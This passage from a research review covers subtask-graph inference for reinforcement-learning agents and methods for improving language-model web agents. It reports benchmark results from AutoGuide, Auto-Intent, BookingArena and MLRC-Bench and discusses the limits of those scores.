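| Method | 4 layers, 13 subtasks | 4 layers, 15 subtasks | 5 layers, 16 subtasks | 6 layers, 16 subtasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest immediate reward | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.178 | 0.228 |
| Reward passed back, no training | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.623 | 0.424 |
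| Trained network | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.527 |

The trained network had the highest score in every column, but its score fell by more than a third from the first column to the last, where the graphs had only three more subtasks and two more layers. Most of the network's ability came from the hand-designed rule, which, without any training, scored at least 80 per cent as much as the trained network.

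Sohn and colleagues also compared the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of subtasks in a simulator and concentrates on the promising ones. The search needed about 32,000 simulated steps in Playground to match the network, which simulates nothing when it acts. When the network guided the search, the two together scored about 0.97 after 33,000 steps, whereas exhaustive search took about 648 million steps to find the best order. These figures exclude training, which began with 256,000 episodes of imitation, so the network saves computation overall only if it is used on many tasks.

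### Working out the graph

In 2018 the agent received a complete and correct graph. Sohn, Woo, Choi and Lee withheld the graph in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020). Their agent first spends a few episodes exploring. At every step, it sees which subtasks are complete and which are currently possible, and it infers the prerequisites from these records.

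Suppose the agent could light the furnace with wood alone or coal alone, but not without fuel. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, turns these records into the rule "wood or coal". If the agent had never tried coal alone, the rule might have been just "wood". The researchers therefore gave the agent a bonus for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks.

They tested the method in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players need certain buildings before they can produce certain units. After 20 episodes, the inferred rules for the game's 163 prerequisites had an average precision above 94 per cent and recall above 96 per cent. Things were nearly always possible when the rules classed them as possible, and the rules missed few of the cases that were possible. The agent also learned to skip buildings that it didn't need.

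Two papers from 2022 describe agents that apply inferred graphs to new tasks. For *Fast Inference and Transfer of Compositional Task Structures for Few-shot Task Generalization*, Sohn, Woo and colleagues (2022) made symbolic versions of the checkout process on 15 real websites, including Amazon and Walmart. Each button or text field was a subtask. After exploring one site, the agent attempted the checkout on a different site without practising there. It succeeded in more than 75 per cent of attempts on each of the five sites in the main results. The agent could already fill in each field correctly, so the experiment tested whether it could order the steps, not whether it could read web pages.

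Liu, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Parameterized Task Structure for Generalization to Unseen Entities*, put variables into the graph, so that one rule for "pick up X" covers apples, pans and other objects. When the agent first meets a cabbage, it finds the familiar object whose name has the most similar word embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in text. It then assumes that the cabbage shares that object's attributes, such as whether it can be sliced. When Liu and colleagues supplied the true attributes of the familiar objects, 82 to 95 per cent of these guesses were right.

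Without practice on the new tasks, the agent succeeded in over 50 per cent of attempts in a simple cooking world, over 20 per cent in a mining world and just over 5 per cent in AI2Thor, a symbolic world modelled on 30 simulated kitchens. After 1,000 steps of practice, the figures were over 90, 80 and 30 per cent. One wrong rule can make a plan fail, which may be why the agent succeeded so rarely in the kitchens even though its guesses about objects were fairly accurate.

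### How much the designers supplied

The obvious objection to all this work is that the researchers had already done the hard part by dividing the world into subtasks, choosing the analogies and, in 2018, drawing the graph. The later papers partly address this objection.

| Study | Supplied by the researchers | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, 2017 | Subtasks, analogies, ordered instructions | Skills, when to change subtask |
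| Sohn and colleagues, 2018 | Subtasks, trained skills, status of each subtask, graph | Order of work |
| *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies*, 2020 | Subtasks, trained skills, status of each subtask | Graph, order of work |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Actions and objects, trained skills, status of each subtask, word embeddings | Graph with variables, attributes of objects, order of work |

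Designers no longer have to provide the graph, and word embeddings partly replace the hand-picked analogies used in 2017. But in every version that infers a graph, the agent still receives error-free information from the environment about which subtasks are complete and which are possible. This helps a great deal, because it makes every situation the agent enters a labeled example of what can or can't be done there.

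Jang, Sohn and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Subtask Graph Generation from Instructional Videos*, tried to do without those reports. Their method, developed with Lee, infers graphs from videos of activities such as performing CPR. A video shows that a step was possible when somebody did it, but never that a step was impossible, so the rule "everything is always possible" fits the videos perfectly. To avoid that rule, the method scores rules higher if they allow each step in fewer situations, and lower if they are complicated. The steps that people had marked in the videos also violated the true graph 29 per cent of the time. Even so, the inferred graphs were closer to human-drawn ones than those from earlier methods. People still had to name the steps, and no agent acted on the graphs.

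Other groups have worked on finding the subtasks automatically. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large language model proposed 22 subgoals for Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft, and their dependencies agreed with the game's rules. That removes much of the designers' work, but the model's training data may have included text about the game or others like it. A language model's knowledge can also be wrong, so the agent in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) revises its graph of which items require which others as it gains experience. The method in *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) learned reusable components from a family of tasks and then solved new tasks from single examples, though only in small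 rule-learning and movement problems. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, but no single experiment here starts from raw images and learns the subtasks, the skills and the graph together.

### Held-out tasks as evidence

Oh and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, so they could change the length of a list while keeping the instructions familiar. This let them separate the effect of length from the effect of novelty. In Playground, Sohn and colleagues could also calculate the best possible score, so a result of 0.527 can be judged against that maximum. They couldn't do this in their mining world because graphs had up to 26 subtasks, which made exhaustive search impractical.

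A held-out task may still share a lot with the training tasks. All the graphs in the 2018 mining world came from one template of crafting recipes, so an agent could learn many of the dependencies once and reuse them. In StarCraft II the prerequisites never change between scenarios, so the researchers didn't train their exploration policy across scenarios. It would have memorized the prerequisites instead of learning how to discover them.

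The designers also decide in advance how the new tasks will differ from the old ones. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real environments will be diverse and unpredictable, so an agent will meet differences that nobody chose. Brooks, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions*, give an example of how much this can matter. They trained the 2017 design on instructions that sometimes required the agent to skip lines or go back, as in "if" and "while" statements, and then tested it on longer lists. It did worse than their own design, especially as the lists grew. The 2017 design's pointer moves one line at a time, which is enough only for a list followed strictly in order. They also tried a version whose pointer could move further, but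 a network that learns how far to jump has no experience of jumps longer than those in training. Their own design learns what kind of line to jump to, so the distance doesn't matter.

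## Benchmark tests of language-model agents

In the subtask experiments, the environment indicated at every step what the agent could do next, but a website does not. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about forums and online shops, but they may still fail to identify which link or button to click on an unfamiliar page with hundreds of them. Lee and his colleagues have tried several ways of supplying this site-specific information, mostly by drawing it from records of earlier attempts.

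### How AutoGuide turns attempts into advice

Fu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AutoGuide*, compared better and worse attempts at the same task and had a language model write down the lesson. One of their examples comes from a copy of the discussion site Reddit, where the agent has to find a particular forum. The method has five steps:

1. Take two trajectories for one task, one of which earned more reward than the other.
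2. Find the first step at which their actions differ. In the Reddit example, this is the opening move.
3. Ask a language model to describe the situation at that point in general terms, without naming any user or forum. Here the description was "On the Reddit main page".
4. Give the model both trajectories and the description, and ask for a guideline that would prevent the mistake. In this case the guideline was that an agent on the Reddit main page that wants a specific forum should click the "Forums" link, right above the "Wiki" link.
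5. File the guideline under its description. If the description means the same as an earlier one, file it under the earlier one.

During a new task, the agent describes its situation before every action and looks for the same description in the file. If it finds a match, it adds the guidelines stored there to its prompt. If there are too many, the language model picks the most relevant ones (two in the web experiments). The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in text that a person can read and correct.

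### What the guidelines added

The baseline was ReAct, a standard way of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. Fu and colleagues also tested guidelines from ExpeL, an earlier method that extracts advice from past attempts but puts all of it in the prompt at every step. The table gives the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and the Reddit section of WebArena, a set of working copies of popular websites.

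| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena, Reddit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 54.5% | 30% | 8.0% |
| ExpeL guidelines | 59.0% | 35% | 21.8% |
| AutoGuide | 79.1% | 46% | 47.1% |

GPT-3.5-turbo chose the actions in ALFWorld and WebShop, and GPT-4-turbo chose them in WebArena. Both are OpenAI models from 2023, so the scores are dated. The scores on the 87 Reddit tasks correspond to 7 successes for ReAct, 19 for ExpeL and 41 for AutoGuide.

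ExpeL and AutoGuide used different guidelines, so the gap between them doesn't come only from matching advice to context. For ALFWorld and WebShop, Fu and colleagues copied the guidelines printed in the ExpeL paper, and for WebArena they wrote their own version of ExpeL. A smaller test in WebShop better separates the effects of the guidelines and the descriptions of the situation. Adding only the descriptions raised success from 30 to 36 per cent, adding only the guidelines raised it to 37, and adding both raised it to 46. More guidelines helped only up to a point, with success at 47 per cent for three at a time and 43 per cent for five.

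In ALFWorld and WebShop, GPT-4-turbo wrote the guidelines and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo followed them, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. In WebArena, one model both wrote and followed the guidelines, but the better trajectories were 19 human demonstrations. The rise from 8.0 to 47.1 per cent therefore measures what an agent can gain from a small set of human demonstrations, not what it can learn on its own.

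A few demonstrations can greatly improve an agent's performance. In a test on live websites with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that also reads images, Fu and colleagues collected six demonstrations, only one of them on the education site Coursera. The number of Coursera tasks the agent completed rose from 1 to 14 out of 20. The problem had probably been a lack of a few facts about the site more than an inability to plan. Some guidelines also helped on other sites. After GPT-4-turbo adapted guidelines from WebShop to WebArena's pages, success on WebArena's shopping tasks doubled from 10.2 to 20.4 per cent.

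### Several guesses at the next move

AutoGuide provides no guidance when the agent's situation matches none of the descriptions in its file. In *Auto-Intent*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to produce a hint for any page. A large language model read recorded demonstrations and labelled each step with an intent of up to three words, such as "selecting date". The small model then learned to predict the next intent from the page and the earlier steps. In use, it passes its most likely predictions as hints to the large model, which considers them all and chooses an action.

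Keeping the intents short helps the list cover more possibilities. If a model produces five long sentences, they may all say the same thing. With three words, changing one usually changes the meaning, as in "selecting time" and "selecting guests".

The main test used Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. An agent gets credit for a step if it picks the right element on the page and performs the right action on it. The table shows the percentage of correct steps without and with hints from the same 7-billion-parameter predictor.

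| Model choosing the action | New tasks | New websites | New kinds of website |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2 → 37.3 | 22.7 → 29.5 | 27.3 → 34.2 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 → 47.6 | 38.4 → 41.2 | 40.2 → 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 37.3 → 44.6 | 34.0 → 36.9 | 37.0 → 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 43.6 → 50.4 | 39.9 → 43.6 | 41.6 → 44.6 |

The hints helped every model on every measure, but less when the website was new, because the predictor had learned from other sites. A model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of recordings to choose actions directly, scored 52.0 per cent on new tasks, better than any large model with hints. On new websites it scored 38.9 per cent, slightly below GPT-4 with hints. Hints therefore make the most sense, compared with training a small model to act directly, when an agent must work on websites outside its training data.

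Kim and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 only the most likely intent. On a sample of 50 tasks from new websites, GPT-4 got 35.8 per cent of steps right with no intents, 37.9 with one and 42.3 with several. When it acted on each of the top five intents separately and an outside judge kept the best result, it got 50.6 per cent right. The right intent was often on the list, but GPT-4 didn't always choose it.

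These scores measure single steps, and one wrong step can fail a whole task, as with the long lists of instructions. In a small live test on WebArena's shopping tasks, hints raised GPT-4's completion rate from 19.0 to 23.8 per cent. Those percentages match 4 and 5 successes in 21 tasks, so the improvement may be a single task.

### Training on attempts that partly failed

Two of Lee's papers from 2025 and 2026 are the most relevant to building and measuring agents. The first, *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trains the lessons into the model's weights instead of putting them in the prompt. The researchers had large Llama models attempt tasks on popular websites and collected 150,000 trajectories, of which only about 16,000 were complete successes.

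To use more of them, the researchers divided each task into constraints and measured the share that the agent had met:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{constraints in the task}}$$

CSR, the constraint satisfaction rate, is the share of a task's constraints that the agent has met. Suppose the task is to find a hotel in New Orleans for three people on 8 February. If the agent sets the city and the date but not the number of guests, and never selects a hotel, it has met two of four constraints and its CSR is 0.5. The program keeps only the part of the trajectory up to the point where the CSR first reached its highest value. If the agent had stopped there as if the task were complete, the program also rewrites the task as "search for hotels in New Orleans on February 8", so that the failed attempt becomes a correct example of an easier task. About 65,000 trajectories had a usable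 part, which gave 300,000 steps for training a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

Logeswaran and colleagues tested it on BookingArena, their new set of 120 tasks on 20 travel websites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Constraints met |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Computer Use (October 2024) | 16.8% | 48.7% |
| Browser Use | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one of the teachers | 22.5% | 52.4% |
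| UI-TARS | 26.7% | 53.6% |
| Trained 24B model | 29.9% | 60.2% |
| OpenAI's Operator (March 2025) | 33.0% | 68.7% |

The trained model could beat a teacher about 17 times its size because it learned mainly from the parts of the teachers' attempts that worked. When trained on complete successes alone, it completed 25.0 per cent of tasks, so the partial successes were useful. Filtering out failures mattered less than one might expect, though. A version that also learned from failed trajectories completed 29.4 per cent of tasks, a difference of half a point, which is less than one of the 120 tasks.

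Operator met more constraints than any other agent, but it often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May instead of 15 May, and a task counts as failed if even one date is wrong.

### Agents that attempt research

A booking task has a known answer. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, gave agents problems that had none, taken from seven competitions at machine learning conferences. The agent receives working code for a simple method and must invent and program a better one. Its score places it between that baseline and the best human entry:

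$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{s_{agent}-s_{baseline}}{s_{human}-s_{baseline}}$$

If the baseline is 60 per cent accurate and the best human method is 80 per cent accurate, an agent that reaches 62 per cent scores 10, and one that falls below 60 per cent scores below zero.

Each agent had eight attempts at each problem, and the best one counted. The top agent used Google's gemini-exp-1206 and averaged 9.3. Most of that came from a competition on predicting rainfall, where it scored 43.1; it averaged 3.7 on the other six. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online.

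The rainfall competition also distorts the test of whether better ideas help. GPT-4o averaged 5.4 on its own and 3.5 when the researchers gave it ideas from leading human entries. Its rainfall score fell from 47.5 to 12.3, and without rainfall the average rose from −1.6 to 2.1. That rise came entirely from a competition on making a model forget chosen data, where the score rose from −18.0 to 6.8. Across the seven problems, human ideas raised the score on three, lowered it on three and made no difference on one. In a separate analysis of repeated attempts, they made it more likely that at least one attempt would close 5 per cent of the gap. The agents also had to get the ideas working in code, and even the top agent fixed only 17.2 per cent of the errors that came up when it ran its programs.

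### Whether stronger models still need the help

In the Auto-Intent results, hints added 6.8 points to GPT-3.5's score on new websites and 2.8 to GPT-4's, and the gap was similar in the other two columns. The GPT results suggest that stronger models need less help, but the larger of the two Llama models gained slightly more on new websites than the smaller one, 3.7 points against 2.9.

In a later Stanford study, *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested an agent on ALFWorld with 18 human-written examples and no guidelines. With the newer GPT-4o, it completed 88 per cent of tasks, compared with the 79 per cent that Fu and colleagues reported for AutoGuide with GPT-3.5-turbo. This suggests that upgrading the model helped at least as much as adding guidelines to the old one, but the comparison is loose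 because the Stanford agent also made a plan before starting and looked up fresh examples for each decision.

The same study suggests that learning from experience is still worthwhile. The smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 73 per cent of tasks with the human-written examples, 84 per cent when it could also consult its own successes from 100 training tasks, and 89 per cent after 3,500. Selecting the most useful successes raised this to 93 per cent. Gains in percentage points have to shrink as scores approach 100, so the share of failures removed is a fairer comparison. AutoGuide, also with 100 training tasks, removed about 54 per cent of ReAct's failures with GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini's own examples removed about 41 per cent after 100 tasks and 59 per cent after 3,500. Sarukkai and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o the same collected examples, so their results don't show how much the stronger model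 would have gained.

Models have since improved a great deal, so the low scores in MLRC-Bench are a poor guide to what agents can do now. These older comparisons also don't settle whether a guideline would help a current model on an unfamiliar website. That probably depends on what the guideline contains. A reminder to check the date before clicking "search" should become unnecessary as models get more careful. But no model can know where a link is on a private website, or what a company's own rule for approving refunds is, until it looks or is told.

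### What scores and company figures can show

Another language model often judges whether an agent has completed a task on a live website, and Logeswaran and colleagues tested how much the score depends on the evidence given to that judge. The judge marked 12.6 per cent of Claude Computer Use's BookingArena tasks as complete when given only the final screenshot, 16.8 per cent when also given the page's address, and 21.8 per cent when given the agent's list of actions as well. The list misled the judge, which often counted "New York" as entered if the agent had tried to type it into a box, whether or not the text had appeared on the page.

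Models that judge ideas can also be too generous. In MLRC-Bench, OpenAI's o1 rated how innovative each agent's method was, and its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the methods' actual performance. Training can improve a judge, at least in mathematics. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, another paper with Lee, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could shift an untrained judge's accuracy score by 3 to 4 points. After training on 1,000 worked examples of checking a solution, their judge beat one trained on about 100 times as much data.

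A pass-or-fail score, even when correct, doesn't show how an agent failed. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, point out that an agent asked for five reviews gets no credit for finding four. They compared two designs on WebArena. The baseline chose each action as it went and completed 38.41 per cent of tasks. The other design planned the whole task in advance and did worse overall, but it picked the right element on the page 89 per cent of the time, a difference that success rates alone don't show. These tests also don't measure the consequences of mistakes. Logeswaran and colleagues, for example, told the model that generated their training tasks to avoid anything that required a payment or a login.

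Companies also test agents on work with real consequences, but they publish much less about it. In a talk on "self-improving" workplace agents, covered by ZDNet Korea in June 2026 (이, 2026, *[현장] LG AI연구원, '자가 진화' 에이전트로 업무 실행력 높인다*), Moontae Lee, who heads a laboratory at LG AI Research, described a system called AI Foundry. The system extracts what a company's employees do and why from documents and databases the company supplies. It turns this into training data for a specialised model, and then into an agent that follows the experts' procedures. Experts assess the agent's work, and their feedback is meant to improve it further.

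LG AI Research said that this approach had improved performance by about 25 per cent in a trial with South Korea's National Pension Service. It planned to test more complex reasoning later in the year before moving to full production. The article doesn't mention Honglak Lee or his papers, so it is not evidence that the system uses AutoGuide or any of the other methods described here. The statement shows that LG has tried its agents with a large public institution, on work that no public benchmark covers. The 25 per cent figure is harder to interpret because LG gave neither the measure nor the starting point. It could mean a rise from 40 to 50 per cent of tasks completed, a rise from 40 to 65 per cent, or an improvement in something else.
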